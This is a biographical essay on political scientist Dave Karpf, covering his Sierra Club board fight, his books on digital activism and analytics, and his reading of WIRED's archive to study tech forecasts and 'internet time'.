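# Dave Karpf: from the study of digital activism to the history of tech futurism

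## From environmental organiser to political scientist

David Karpf, who also publishes as Dave Karpf, is a political scientist at George Washington University in Washington, DC. He studies how advocacy groups recruit people, raise money and put pressure on governments, and his first two books were about how the internet changed that work. In 2018 he read the complete back catalogue of the technology magazine WIRED, and he has since turned to the history of Silicon Valley's predictions. In *PRE-ORDER*, an announcement to newsletter readers, Karpf (2026) writes that the faded futurism of the 1990s sounds identical to the promises of today's technology executives. That comparison is most of the reason people now read a scholar of activism on AI, because AI companies ask investors and governments to act on a forecast, and Karpf can compare it with many earlier ones. The posts on his author page,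 *Dave Karpf*, cover AI coding tools, the finances of the AI boom, elections, newspapers and climate politics. A book that grew out of the newsletter, *Vaporware, Inc.*, comes out on 12 January 2027. Vaporware is a product that a company announces and promotes but delivers late or never.

Karpf began as an environmental organiser. He joined the Sierra Club, one of the oldest and largest environmental organisations in the United States, on his sixteenth birthday, according to *David Karpf*, his statement to voters in the club's 2024 board election. In high school he joined its student-run arm, the Sierra Student Coalition, which "quickly became my entire personality", as Karpf (2026) writes in *New Flaming Hydra Essay, plus some early Vaporware reviews*. By 1998 he was directing the coalition's national training programme. He took a year off from college to serve as its National Director in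 1999, and in 2000 he coordinated the national campaign to keep new roads out of wild public forests. His George Washington University faculty profile, *David Karpf*, lists a BA in politics from Oberlin College (2002) and an MA (2006) and PhD (2009) in political science from the University of Pennsylvania.

### The fight for the Sierra Club's board

In his first year at Pennsylvania, Karpf was also the Sierra Club's volunteer vice president for training, and that spring he ran for its national board. The seat was worth contesting because of the club's structure. Staff run most advocacy nonprofits and direct the volunteers, but *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement to suit its own* (Karpf, 2025) describes the Sierra Club as a federated civic association, with volunteer-led chapters in every state, smaller groups in most localities, and directors elected by the members.

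Few Sierra Club members voted in its board elections. The California Supreme Court's opinion in *Club Members v. Sierra Club* (2008) describes the election rules and turnout. Fifteen directors served staggered three-year terms, so five seats came up each year. A nominating committee picked a slate, and anyone else could get on the ballot by petition. Between 1999 and 2003, turnout never rose much above 10 per cent and once fell to 8.7 per cent. With 700,000 members, that meant some 60,000 to 70,000 ballots, few enough for an organised minority to have considerable influence.

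One such minority wanted the club to campaign for lower immigration, arguing that population growth harms the environment. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *A 'Takeover' Timeline*, this faction put the question to the members in 1998 and lost by 60 per cent to 40. It then sought board seats, winning one in 2002 and two more in 2003, and backed five candidates for 2004. If all five had won, the faction would have held eight of the fifteen seats. Outside groups hostile to immigration meanwhile urged their supporters to join the club before 31 January 2004, the last day for new members to qualify to vote. The dates and vote shares are a matter of record, but the Law Center was not a neutral source, since its co-founder Morris Dees stood in the same election purely to warn members against the challengers.

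Karpf ran on the other side, with the group Groundswell Sierra. The sitting board helped his side by voting on 30 January to send chapter newsletters an article about the danger of a takeover and to attach an "urgent election notice" to the voting papers. The notice named outside groups that might be trying to intervene. Three of the challengers sued the club in February: Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado; David Pimentel, a Cornell professor; and Frank Morris, who had run the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anti-Immigration Candidates Sue Sierra Club Over Board Election*, they argued that the club was breaking California law by spending its money against them. Lamm also objected to being held guilty by association with extremist groups, and called the charge of racism character assassination. The three dropped the suit nine days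 after filing it.

Karpf was among the five winners, who finished well ahead of the petition candidates, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. All five had the nominating committee's endorsement and supported the club's neutrality on immigration, The Washington Times (2004) reported, while backers of the losing slate complained that club staff had tried to intimidate voters. The winners called the challenge a "takeover", although the challengers had qualified for the ballot under the rules and the club's leadership used the club's own mailings to beat them.

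A second lawsuit went on for years. Robert van de Hoek, another defeated candidate, and a group called Club Members for an Honest Election had failed to get a restraining order before the vote. Several months after the vote, they expanded their complaint, asking a judge to remove five directors, replace them with van de Hoek and four other losing candidates, and keep Karpf and the four who had won with him off the 2005 ballot. Karpf has recalled faxing papers to the club's lawyer from his department's office while he was a graduate student.

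The trial court gave summary judgment to the club and dismissed the whole complaint, and neither plaintiff challenged that ruling. The California Supreme Court heard a narrower dispute about the state's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants ask for early dismissal of suits that target their political speech. The law exempts suits brought solely in the public interest. In December 2008 the court held that this suit did not qualify for the exemption, because the plaintiffs had also sought board seats and other advantages for their own side. Smith (2008), in *Court Puts Its Foot Down in Struggle for Sierra Club Control*, reported the decision as the end of a long power struggle. In practice Karpf's seat had been safe since the trial court's ruling, and he kept it until 2010.

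### What makes someone a member

The Sierra Club is a legacy advocacy group, a membership organisation funded by dues and direct mail, with offices and a permanent staff. While Karpf sat on its board, the netroots were growing fast on the American left. These were progressive political groups and blogs that organised mainly over the internet from the late 1990s on. In *book announcement*, a 2012 message to fellow internet researchers, Karpf applies the label to groups as different as the blogging community Daily Kos, Democracy for America with its local affiliates, and MoveOn, which works on whatever issue is in the news.

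MoveOn mattered most to Karpf. Two software entrepreneurs, Joan Blades and Wes Boyd, started it during the Clinton impeachment with a web petition asking Congress to censure the president and "move on". A hundred thousand people signed within a week. *The MoveOn Effect*, a conference paper by Karpf (2009), reports that MoveOn's email list had passed 4.5 million by the end of 2008 and that the organisation counted everyone on it as a member.

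At the Sierra Club, a member was someone who paid dues. As a student, Karpf was reading about political associations that all claimed "members", while as a director of the club he was learning that the word covered two different relationships. The scholarly literature was not much help, because the internet had changed between 1999 and 2004 and what he read in graduate school already felt dated. The difference between the two relationships had practical consequences for the board. Karpf told voters in 2024 that the club's revenues had declined throughout his six years as a director, and that the board had to make hard choices about what to cut.

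In the 2009 paper, Karpf places the puzzle in a longer history taken from the political scientist Theda Skocpol. Until the 1960s, members of the big American civic associations went to meetings, held office and thought of themselves as Elks or Rotarians. Then computerised mailing lists made it possible to fund a national organisation by post, and a member became a person who sent a cheque. MoveOn changed the meaning again, in Karpf's terms from "small donor" to "message recipient". The Sierra Club combined the first two kinds of membership, with both elected volunteers and postal fundraising.

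Cost explains a lot of the last change. Postage on a thousand letters is ten times the postage on a hundred, so a group that works by mail wants a short list of people likely to give. Emailing ten thousand people costs about as much as emailing a hundred, so keeping people who never respond does no harm. Karpf himself raises the obvious objection that this makes the word "member" meaningless, since someone who once forwarded a funny MoveOn video may count as a member without knowing it. He answers partly that writing a cheque once a year wasn't much participation either, and partly that MoveOn can recruit some of the people on a huge list into phone banks, house parties and local councils.

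The paper also discusses takeovers, though it doesn't mention the attempt Karpf had helped to defeat. A group whose members can vote has to worry about who joins, and the Sierra Club had a 133-page manual on political endorsements, with rules designed to keep outsiders from swamping the process. MoveOn didn't have this worry, because if a candidate's supporters signed up in bulk to swing one of its online votes, its list just got longer. But MoveOn's members had much less power. The staff polled them often and took the answers seriously, but chose the questions and could stop asking. Karpf describes MoveOn's democracy as a matter of philosophy rather than bylaws. Even a Sierra Club member who ignored every mailing could vote each spring on a third of the board's seats, while MoveOn's members had no such vote.

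This became the dissertation. Karpf told an audience in North Carolina that he wrote its first word in 2006 (The Daily Tar Heel, 2013), and he was due to defend it in June 2009 under the title "Power Laws and Internet-Mediated Organizations". He interviewed senior people in the new groups and closely read their websites and emails. In the paper, he thanks the Sierra Club's directors as "a useful early sounding board". Karpf was a director of one kind of group and was judging another that competed for the same donors. If this biased the work, it does not seem to have done so in favour of his own side, since he is a good deal more impressed by MoveOn than by the organisations that came before it.

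### Studying one's own mistakes

Karpf's second, more personal reason for choosing the topic is that he had been wrong about it twice. At a conference in 1999, while he was running the Sierra Student Coalition, he met a former member of its staff who was now directing MoveOn. After the man had described the group and left, Karpf told a friend that MoveOn was never going to work.

Karpf made his second mistake early in Howard Dean's campaign for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. A friend who had announced a meeting online called to ask for advice on running it. Karpf gave the advice, but he believed nobody would come to a meeting because of an online notice, and he wondered how to tell his friend. People did come, in such numbers that the Dean campaign is partly remembered for meetings arranged online.

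Some of his early scepticism was justified. In 1999, the year he dismissed MoveOn, vendors were offering the student coalition a service that would fax its petitions digitally to members of Congress. Karpf thought it was a novelty that changed nothing, since students could deliver the paper themselves, and he still thinks he was probably right at the time. His two misjudgements were about whether people who met online would then act together in person.

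He connects all this with a pessimism that began in the climate movement. In the early 2000s he and his fellow activists believed they had about a decade to make real progress before things started to get very bad, and he has seen little since to suggest they had the timing wrong. He says that leaving activism for research was itself an act of pessimism. But a pessimist has good reason to examine his own errors, because things might be better than he thought where he was wrong. So he has since made it a rule to find what he was wrong about and study it.

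Karpf was still describing the habit this way in November 2026, when he told the writer Benjamin Riley that "my one trick" is to take seriously what you believed at an earlier time and then ask what you got wrong. In the interview, which Riley (2026) published as *Back to the Futurity*, Karpf applied the trick to AI. He said that AI's effect on programming was barely visible when he finished the core of the new book in January, and that mathematicians were now impressed by AI.

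The evidence for the habit comes mostly from Karpf himself, long after the events, and people tend to tidy their origin stories. His account is more credible because the errors he describes are specific and a little embarrassing, and because his dissertation does examine the organisation he had dismissed. As a method, the habit is less useful for beliefs that events have not yet corrected.

### University posts

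Karpf spent the last year of his doctorate, 2008–09, as a resident fellow at the University of Virginia's Miller Center of Public Affairs. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Brown University's Taubman Center for Public Policy in 2009–10 and a visiting fellowship at Yale's Information Society Project in 2010–11. He was an assistant professor of journalism and media studies at Rutgers University when Oxford University Press published his first book in May 2012.

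That July the university in Washington announced his appointment in *SMPA Welcomes Two New Full-Time Professors to Faculty* (2012). He joined its School of Media and Public Affairs as an assistant professor on 1 August, and said he was drawn partly by its closeness to the advocacy organisations he studied. He later became an associate professor, the rank he still holds. *David Karpf*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences profile from around the time of the WIRED project, also lists him as the school's associate director. He teaches courses that include one on the history of the digital future and one on strategic political communication. In the second, he begins each week with the news and asks what the people in it were trying to achieve with their tactics. By August 2025 he was less confident that the standard frameworks still fitted American politics, as he admitted in *What it's like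 being a political communication professor right now*.

In May 2024 he rejoined the Sierra Club's board after fourteen years away. The club was short of money and quarrelling in public, and he has said he would not have run if he had thought all was well. As a scholar of movements, he had also come to believe that federated associations like the Sierra Club are uniquely powerful and almost impossible to start from scratch.

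## Two books on how the internet changed activism

Karpf turned his dissertation into *The MoveOn Effect* (2012), in which he argues that cheap email changed how advocacy groups fund themselves, and therefore which kinds of groups do well. In Journalist's Resource's *Research chat* (2012), an interview from the summer the book came out, he explained that the title refers to changes in how groups define their members and raise money from them, not to how often MoveOn won.

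### Small donations and small staffs

Emailing a whole list costs almost nothing, so a group can write to its members whenever there is news. This let MoveOn make a new kind of appeal, for which direct mail had been too slow. It would show its members a television advert about the issue of the moment and ask for ten dollars to put it on the air.

Money raised this way suits some organisations much better than others. People who give ten dollars for an advert expect it to be spent on that advert. Legacy advocacy groups had more freedom with income from direct mail, which they used for offices, permanent staff and human resources departments. MoveOn had 30 or 40 staff in 2012 and no offices, so it could run on donations for individual actions. Its staff could also switch issues to follow the news, whereas a group staffed entirely by wildlife specialists has to keep working on wildlife while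 Congress debates a war. Karpf calls groups like MoveOn "internet-mediated issue generalists".

The older groups could see what was happening but had trouble copying it. Many put their direct-mail appeals online, which did little for organisations with high fixed costs. Karpf told Journalist's Resource that he thought lost revenue, rather than blogs, had undermined newspapers, and that advocacy groups were perhaps three to five years behind them. He expected some kinds of work to be underfunded as a result, though he didn't yet know which.

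Many internet enthusiasts were making a different claim at the time. Clay Shirky's *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), subtitled "The Power of Organizing Without Organizations", argued that people who can find each other easily online have much less need of formal institutions. Karpf answers that the internet had produced "organizing through different organizations". MoveOn had no headquarters, but it had employees who kept the list, chose what to test and decided what to ask for. Karpf was closer to the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who had predicted in 2003 that a radical change in communications would open the way to "post-bureaucratic" organisations. Nine years later, Karpf could study the organisations that had emerged. He found that new groups were doing most of the innovating while the Sierra Club, the Environmental Defense Fund and the American Civil Liberties Union lagged behind,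 which Bimber's book had not made clear.

### MoveOn, Daily Kos and Democracy for America

Karpf examines four of the new groups: MoveOn, Daily Kos, Democracy for America and the Progressive Change Campaign Committee. The British political communication scholar Darren Lilleker (2015) reviewed the book together with Daniel Kreiss's *Taking Our Country Back*, a history of the Dean and Obama campaigns. He explains that Karpf sorts the new groups into three types, and describes MoveOn as a membership and fundraising organisation whose power lies in its database. A few staff can pick an issue, write a message and reach the people likely to care about it within minutes, usually with a simple request to sign a petition, give money or contact Congress.

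Daily Kos readers also write for the site, and they talk to one another as well as to the people who run it, so Karpf treats political blogs as associations rather than as journalism. A community of readers can supply volunteers, money and press attention. In the 2006 Senate race in Virginia, Daily Kos backed the Democrat James Webb through the primary and the general election, and helped spread the news that the Republican incumbent, George Allen, had used a racist slur on camera. Webb won narrowly. Karpf thinks the blog may have made the difference, though in such a close race many other factors could have done so too. Lilleker adds that bloggers find it harder to influence a candidate who has taken office, partly because their views are usually more radical than those of the politicians they help elect.

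Democracy for America, which came out of Howard Dean's presidential campaign, is Karpf's example of a "neo-federated" association. It kept the local groups of the older civic federations and used the internet to help them form and meet, which Karpf calls "online tools for offline action". This type is the most like the Sierra Club. An email list does less to create it than it does for the other types, because somebody in each town still has to run the meeting.

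### Why conservatives lagged

Conservatives had cheap email too, so it cannot be the whole explanation. According to Karpf, they repeatedly tried and failed to build their own versions of the netroots. He explains the difference with a theory of "outparty innovation incentives". The party out of power is readier to try new methods because it has lost with the old ones, while the party in power has little reason to change methods that have just worked. Democrats were out of the White House from 2001 to 2009, when most of the netroots groups appeared.

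On this theory, the left's lead should have been temporary. Republicans became the out-party when Barack Obama took office in January 2009, and within months they had the Tea Party, a loose conservative protest movement. Karpf saw the Tea Party as a label that many separate groups shared, without the common values that would let it work as MoveOn did. But by his theory, conservatives now had a strong incentive to catch up, and three years was too short to tell whether they would.

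In Lilleker's summary, Karpf also gives reasons unrelated to who is in power. The internet's culture of openness and participation suited progressives. Conservative groups preferred to inform and persuade their supporters and tended to avoid interaction, and hostile visitors could hijack their forums. These reasons would still favour the left after an election, so they do not fit well with a theory of incentives. In his 2012 review for The New Republic, *America on the Brink of Oligarchy*, Paul Starr credits Karpf with rejecting the idea of an inherent left-wing advantage, but is unsure that the out-party pattern would hold in other times and places. The book could not settle that question because the party in power changed only once in the period it covered.

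### Evidence and reception

Karpf uses case studies based on interviews and participant observation. An appendix gives notes on how to study internet-mediated organisations. The case studies show well how such a group spends its day and why its staff need no offices. They are weaker at explaining why groups succeed, because Karpf mostly chose groups that had succeeded. The chapter on conservatives helps, because it is the only one that lets him compare successes with failures.

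The American Political Science Association gave the book a Best Book Award. Starr, a Princeton sociologist, called the case studies careful and found the main argument convincing. He reviewed it beside *The Unheavenly Chorus*, in which Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady found that richer and better-educated Americans dominate political activity online just as they do offline. They suggested that the internet might be a "weapon of the strong". Starr accepted their figures and said that Karpf's work did not contradict them, but he thought they had missed that an organisation funded by ten-dollar donations doesn't need a rich patron, even if most of its donors are comfortably off. Starr also liked that the new groups worked on many issues, because the American left had split into specialised organisations with separate agendas. He did not think the new groups could replace those organisations,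 since they lacked the staff for work such as litigation.

Lilleker thought the book very important but was more doubtful about what the netroots had achieved. He cited Karpf's estimate that advocacy groups could count no more than 0.38 per cent of the population as activists, which is a little over a million Americans and not far from the level before the internet. So the organisations had changed much more than the number of people active in them. Lilleker also worried that grassroots voices were becoming easier to ignore, because cheap communication made politics noisier and each issue held attention only until the next one. He pointed out that conditions already favoured the Democrats in 2008, the year of the Obama victory that people often cited as proof of what online organising could do.

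A more common complaint about groups like MoveOn was "clicktivism", the charge that signing an online petition is a feeble substitute for real activism. Karpf thinks this presents a false choice. Paper petitions did not change the world by themselves either, and in a serious campaign a petition, on paper or online, is the first of many steps. He sometimes criticised campaigns that lacked the later steps. In the spring of 2012 an online video calling for the capture of the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony reached an enormous audience, helped by celebrities such as Justin Bieber. The organisers then asked supporters to put up posters in their cities, but Karpf could not see how this would lead to an arrest.

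### Digital listening

While studying the netroots, Karpf noticed their staff settling tactical arguments with data, in a way he had never seen as an organiser and did not understand. He made this the subject of his second book, *Analytic Activism* (Karpf, 2016). He was interested in what organisations could learn by listening, whereas most writing about the internet and politics had been about who could now publish and be heard.

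He calls this digital listening. Some of it requires supporters to take part knowingly, as when a group sends a weekly survey or opens a forum on a proposed campaign. Much of it is passive. Staff can collect and compare data on which emails supporters open, which petitions they sign and which posts they share. The most common tool is the A/B test, in which a group sends two versions of a message to random samples of its list and keeps the one that does better. In an article adapted from the book, Karpf (2016) writes that the leading nonprofits review several such signals, and the results of recent experiments, in their weekly leadership meetings. A group can use what it learns this way to choose tactics and issues as well as to improve its subject lines, a practice Karpf calls analytic activism.

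Members also gain some influence over the group, though many don't know it, through what Karpf calls "passive democratic feedback". If nobody opens the emails about an issue, MoveOn's staff find out the same day and can drop the issue. Karpf approved of advocacy groups using this kind of feedback, though he conceded that it could add to polarisation. He had misgivings about newspapers testing their headlines in the same way, because he wanted headlines to be accurate and testing seemed to make them more extreme.

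The chapter on petitions compares three websites that offered the public similar services. As Karpf later described them, one was run by MoveOn, an advocacy group, one by Change.org, a for-profit company with a social mission, and one by the White House. He wanted to show that the kind of organisation behind a site affected the kind of petition it promoted. An advocacy group has political goals to advance, for instance, while a company also has to earn money from its users. In this fuller reply to the critics of clicktivism, he argued that nobody can say whether online petitions work without asking who is running them and as part of what campaign. The next chapter covers Upworthy, a site that became famous for testing headlines until its stories spread on Facebook.

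### From an email test to a campaign

Suppose a group with a million addresses has to choose between fighting a bank merger and a gas pipeline. Staff draw two random samples of 10,000 people and send each sample a petition on one of the issues. 500 people (5 per cent) sign the merger petition, and 600 (6 per cent) sign the pipeline petition. If the two issues were equally popular, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 500 tests. The staff can be fairly sure that more of their members will sign the pipeline petition, so they send it to the whole list, and the pipeline becomes the week's campaign. Karpf says large groups run daily tests on 10,000 people before lunch.

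In *Analytic Activism*, Karpf sets two boundaries on where this works, the "analytics floor" and the "analytics frontier". The floor is a minimum scale. A local group with 2,000 addresses could run the same test with 1,000 people in each sample and get the same rates, 50 signatures against 60. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three, so the group would have learned almost nothing. Most local organisations have this problem, and better software won't solve it. Analytic activism therefore gives an advantage to groups that are already big.

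The frontier is roughly the point past which the data no longer capture what matters, and large groups run into it too. Suppose the staff in the example had also invited everyone who signed to a meeting at their representative's local office, and 60 of the merger petition's signers came but only 20 of the pipeline petition's. The group should fight the pipeline if it goes by signatures but the merger if it goes by attendance, and the test can't determine which measure to use. In practice, groups tend to count signatures because the software records them automatically, while someone has to count attendance in person. Karpf quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely's line "You are what you measure" to warn of the danger in this habit.

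The staff also wouldn't learn whether the bank's regulators cared about petitions, or what people who weren't on the list thought. They would learn only what their members already believed. Karpf writes that conversation changes people, while digital listening "merely records them as they already are". Before there were tests like these, a group that wanted the views of ten thousand supporters had to talk to them, which was slow. Karpf thinks the slowness did some good, because people who spend hours arguing over a plan become committed to it and learn political skills.

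He advises combining the data with other sources, such as phone calls to active volunteers, surveys and hard questions to allied groups, and treating a test result as one more input to a strategist's judgement. This is sensible, but he is a little vague about what to do when the sources disagree. People in a meeting are likely to give more weight to a number from this morning's test than to somebody's impression of a phone call.

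### The media theory of movement power

Part of *Analytic Activism* sets out Karpf's "media theory of movement power". People who study protest have often looked at the strengths and weaknesses of activists and of the people they are trying to influence. Karpf adds the media system, meaning both the technology and the habits of the news organisations that use it. He argues that a tactic gains much of its force from how well it fits the media of its day, so a tactic that worked in one period may fail in another even if activists carry it out just as well.

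His main example is the civil rights march in Selma, Alabama, on 7 March 1965, later known as Bloody Sunday. Karpf (2017), in an excerpt from the book, relies on the political scientist Taeku Lee's account. About 600 people marched through the town and over the Edmund Pettus Bridge, where some fifty state troopers and several dozen members of Sheriff Jim Clark's posse were waiting with clubs and gas masks. Clark was notorious for his bigotry and temper, and the movement had chosen Selma partly for that reason. The police attacked the marchers, and news crews filmed it. That evening ABC interrupted the film *Judgment at Nuremberg* to show the footage. American viewers then had only three networks.

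Karpf then removes one element at a time. If Clark had let the marchers pass, they would have just gone home tired. Without the cameras, the beatings would have joined a long history of violence against Black southerners that the rest of the country never saw. He also imagines the same march in 2015, with plenty of cameras but a divided audience. Fewer people would have seen the footage on the evening news, and partisan commentators would have begun reinterpreting it at once. This last claim now looks too confident, because in 2020 a bystander's phone video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd reached most of the country and set off enormous protests. But the video reached people through social media first, which is the kind of change in the media system that Karpf was telling activists to study.

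Karpf also applies the theory to his own movement. The journalist Nicholas Lemann had blamed the failure of climate legislation in 2010 on environmental groups that could no longer organise thousands of events, as the founders of Earth Day had in 1970. Karpf replies that they still could, and cites Step It Up, a campaign that held 1,410 events on a single day in April 2007. The writer Bill McKibben and seven students at Middlebury College had started it six months earlier. Karpf was in Washington that day and had heard about little else for weeks on email lists and blogs. His mother had been a welfare rights organiser and his father had voted for Ralph Nader, but when he went to their house he found that neither of them knew it was happening, whereas in 1970 they would have heard about it on the evening news.

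Karpf attributes the difference to how the media amplified the two days, not to the number of events, and adds in passing that Congress had become harder to move. But he leaves out the number of people. By the usual estimate, some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, about a tenth of the population, and Congress would have found a crowd that size hard to overlook under any media system. The story about his parents is better evidence, because it shows a movement reaching its intended audience very efficiently and almost nobody else.

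His more recent example is Black Lives Matter. Activists used hashtags to link separate police killings into one story. After a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, the volume of discussion on Twitter led broadcasters to send reporters there. The reporters' presence then shaped what happened, much as the cameras had in Selma.

### Published a month after the election

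Karpf handed in the revised manuscript of *Analytic Activism* in March 2016, when he still thought somebody would beat Donald Trump in the Republican primary. Oxford University Press published it in December, a month after Trump won the presidency. Karpf now says the chapters on petitions and Upworthy are both the strongest in the book and the most dated. He recommends them to anyone who wants to know what progressive digital politics was like in 2013 and 2014.

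In the article he adapted for nonprofits that winter, Karpf still defended testing, arguing that an unpredictable president made it more valuable because old tactics might stop working without warning. His warning proved right for petitions, at least. *On the declining relevance of digital petitions* calls them a mostly outdated tactic and notes that the Trump years instead brought record-setting marches and a revival of local organising. It attributes part of the decline to a widespread sense that officials no longer see listening to citizens as a core part of their job. An A/B test would not have detected this, because it could show staff which petition most members would sign but not whether the person it was addressed to still cared.

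The media theory has lasted better, and Karpf regards it as the most relevant part of the book. When he presented it to activists in 2017, he told them to look for new sources of power in changes to the media system. But a few technology companies now controlled that system and could change its algorithms whenever they liked. He became more interested in those companies, and in how they had become so powerful, than in the groups trying to use them. In 2018 he began reading the back issues of WIRED.

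## Reading the WIRED archive and the idea of internet time

Karpf had been thinking about the speed of change online since 2012, when he published both his first book, *The MoveOn Effect*, and an article called "Social Science Research Methods in Internet Time". Internet time is the idea that the internet changes so fast that findings, rules and firms are soon out of date. People in Silicon Valley were proud of this speed, but Karpf thought it made the internet harder to study.

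### A problem for researchers

Most social science methods assume that other things stay equal while the researcher studies one of them. Academic journals are slow, so even a flawless study with data from 2008 might come out in 2012, when its findings no longer described the sites and devices people were using. Karpf's favourite example was a 1995 essay in which the technology writer James Gleick argued that the internet would never become a popular medium for pornography because the content was too grainy and slow.

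Karpf gives a more scholarly example in *Why Understanding the Digital Citizen Proves So Difficult*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences paper from about 2019. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam worried that the internet was keeping people at their desks and away from their neighbours. Later studies found that it often strengthened people's offline ties. Karpf doesn't think they proved Putnam wrong. In the 1990s, going online meant sitting at a clunky computer that tied up the phone line, but a few years later people could take the internet with them to a community event. Both findings may have been right for their time. Kevin Munger, another political scientist, calls this a problem of "temporal validity".

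Newer methods had their own problems, mostly with data. Researchers could use Sitemeter to compare the traffic of political blogs, but it covered only blogs that had signed up for it. Quantcast measured whole domains, so it couldn't separate a blog hosted by The New York Times from the rest of the newspaper's site. Two doctoral students told Karpf they had abandoned or reworked promising projects because the Wayback Machine, the main public archive of old web pages, had not saved the pages they needed.

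Karpf recommended transparency and "kludginess". Researchers should say plainly what is wrong with their data and accept an inelegant workaround if it lets them answer an important question. This modest advice doesn't solve the problem of findings going out of date. But the alternative was to study only what established methods could handle, and that range was getting narrower online.

Karpf also wrote in the article that the internet of 2012 was radically different from the internet of 2007 or 2002, and that the internet of 2022 would surely be radically different too.

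### Twenty-five years of WIRED in six weeks

Shortly before WIRED turned 25 in 2018, Karpf mentioned to one of its editors that he had always wanted to read the whole archive, and the editor offered to publish the result. Karpf read every issue from 1993 to 2017 cover to cover in about six weeks, to see what people at the time had thought was coming and whether they kept being wrong in the same way. He then wrote "Why the Future Never Arrives" for the anniversary issue.

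He also listed about three articles a year that best captured the magazine's mood, and published the list with his notes years later. In *A WIRED compendium*, Karpf points out that the digital revolution announced in the first issues consisted of interactive television, virtual reality and electronic bulletin boards. The World Wide Web did not get a feature until the end of 1994.

Some of the forecasts were wrong. In 1999 WIRED gave a cover story to Digiscent, a company that planned to send smells over the internet. The novelist Michael Crichton predicted in 1993 that the American mass media would vanish within ten years, because people would want accurate, comprehensive information and would pay for it online. News organisations did get into serious trouble, but not mainly because the public wanted more facts. Writers also said throughout the 1990s that the internet would destroy television,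 but in 2013 the magazine ran a cover story on how good television had become.

The archive also contains accurate forecasts. In the same year as Crichton's article, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor warned that in the worst case a few huge corporations would run networks that fostered addiction. A 1994 article on advertising anticipated much of how websites would later make money from personal data. Karpf criticizes the forecasts that kept returning, such as virtual reality, which WIRED promised in 1993 and again in 2014.

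Far more people heard of Karpf because of a joke he made on Twitter in August 2019. After reports of bedbugs in The New York Times newsroom, he wrote that the bedbugs were the paper's columnist Bret Stephens. Hardly anyone noticed until Stephens emailed Karpf to complain and copied in the provost of Karpf's university. Karpf posted the email, and it became national news. In *Rescuing the Future from Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2022), he said the episode was what he was best known for, though it was just fun and not research.

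### Much the same internet

That year Karpf also published "Something I No Longer Believe In: Is Internet Time Slowing Down?", in which he gave up his 2012 assumption after reading the archive. Between 1993 and about 2010, almost any two issues a few years apart described different internets, with different leading companies and different ways of getting online. After that, the magazine kept announcing revolutions that didn't happen. In 2010 it said that tablets would change the world, but when Karpf read the story to his wife, she asked whether an iPad wasn't just an iPhone with a bigger screen. In 2014 it said that wearable devices would be as big as the smartphone.

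Karpf told Hendrix that the internet of 2012 was Apple, Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Amazon, and that the internet of 2022 was the same companies plus TikTok. He also compares two eight-year periods. The first, from 1993 to 2001, runs from Mosaic, the browser that brought the web to the public, through the whole dot-com boom. The second, from 2014 to 2022, begins with WIRED presenting the Oculus headset as the arrival of virtual reality and ends with the industry still saying that the headset was about to change everything.

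He proposes two causes. One is that dominant companies bought their competitors. In the 1990s a new company might have displaced a company like Facebook, but in the 2010s Facebook could buy the newcomer first. The other is that no device since the iPhone has mattered as much to ordinary consumers. These causes would have different remedies, because regulators can block a merger but can't do much about the lack of a new device that people want.

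The change in devices was easy to notice. In *Bullet Points* in 2024, Karpf recalled a flat-screen television that cost $8,000 in 1996. A reader who couldn't afford it then could wait a few years for a better and cheaper one. This was the everyday experience of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2021 the "e" key on Karpf's laptop stopped working, and he found that he had bought the machine in 2012. The nine-year-old laptop was otherwise fine, whereas a computer that old would have been useless when he started college in 1997.

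The slowdown matters for politics because technology companies had used internet time as an argument against regulation. They argued that if the industry changes every three years, a law will be out of date before it takes effect. Karpf thinks they had a point in the early years, since a rule written in 2001 would not have anticipated the spread of Wi-Fi two or three years later. The argument is much weaker if the same few companies dominate the industry for a decade.

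A list of companies is a crude measure, though. Facebook and YouTube kept their names while they copied TikTok's endless short videos, and many Americans who had no smartphone in 2012 had one by 2022. Someone who counted hours spent on a phone, instead of large firms, would find much more change. When a reader wanted to quantify internet time, Karpf conceded that this would be hard, partly because people disagree about what counts as an innovation and when to call one a failure. In his paper for the American Academy, he nevertheless stressed how different the internet of 2019 was from that of 2009.

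The comparison is also out of date. In a later interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Karpf said the giant platforms had looked like fixed objects until 2022, when interest rates rose and technology stocks fell. ChatGPT came out that November, five months after his conversation with Hendrix. The slowdown seems to describe roughly 2010 to 2022 well, but it was a mistake to treat either it or the earlier speed as permanent.

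### The Long Boom

Every semester, Karpf assigns his students "The Long Boom", the cover story of WIRED's July 1997 issue. Peter Schwartz, a futurist, and Peter Leyden, the magazine's features editor, wrote it as a history of the years 1980 to 2020, although more than half of those years were still to come. They argued that with the Cold War over, countries would deregulate, privatise and open their markets, while new technology made everyone richer. They predicted that Russia would have the basics of a solid economy by about 2005. They also expected that fossil fuels would become clean, Americans would welcome immigrants and feel generous towards people left behind, and humans would reach Mars by 2020.

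In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf picks out the forecasts that are hardest to read today. One is that by about 2000 the American government would collect so much tax that the deficit would disappear, leaving money to tackle stubborn social problems. The first half came true, since the federal budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001. Tax cuts, a recession and two wars followed. Karpf argues that Leyden's forecasts go wrong when he turns from technology to social behaviour. The surplus fits that argument well, because the forecast was right about the money coming in but wrong about what politicians would do with it.

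The article grew into a book, with Joel Hyatt as a third author. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Mapping Out the Next 20 Year Boom*, the book assumed sustainable growth of 4 to 6 per cent a year. American economic growth has since averaged about 2 per cent a year.

The best-known part of the article is now a sidebar of ten "scenario spoilers" that might cut the boom short. They included an uncontrollable plague, Russia becoming a kleptocracy and European integration grinding to a halt. The list circulates on social media so often that Snopes investigated it in *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* and confirmed it was real. Karpf gives the authors little credit for it, because the article itself barely discusses the spoilers or how to prevent them. He compares it to an 11,000-word description of a picnic that mentions in passing that it might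 rain.

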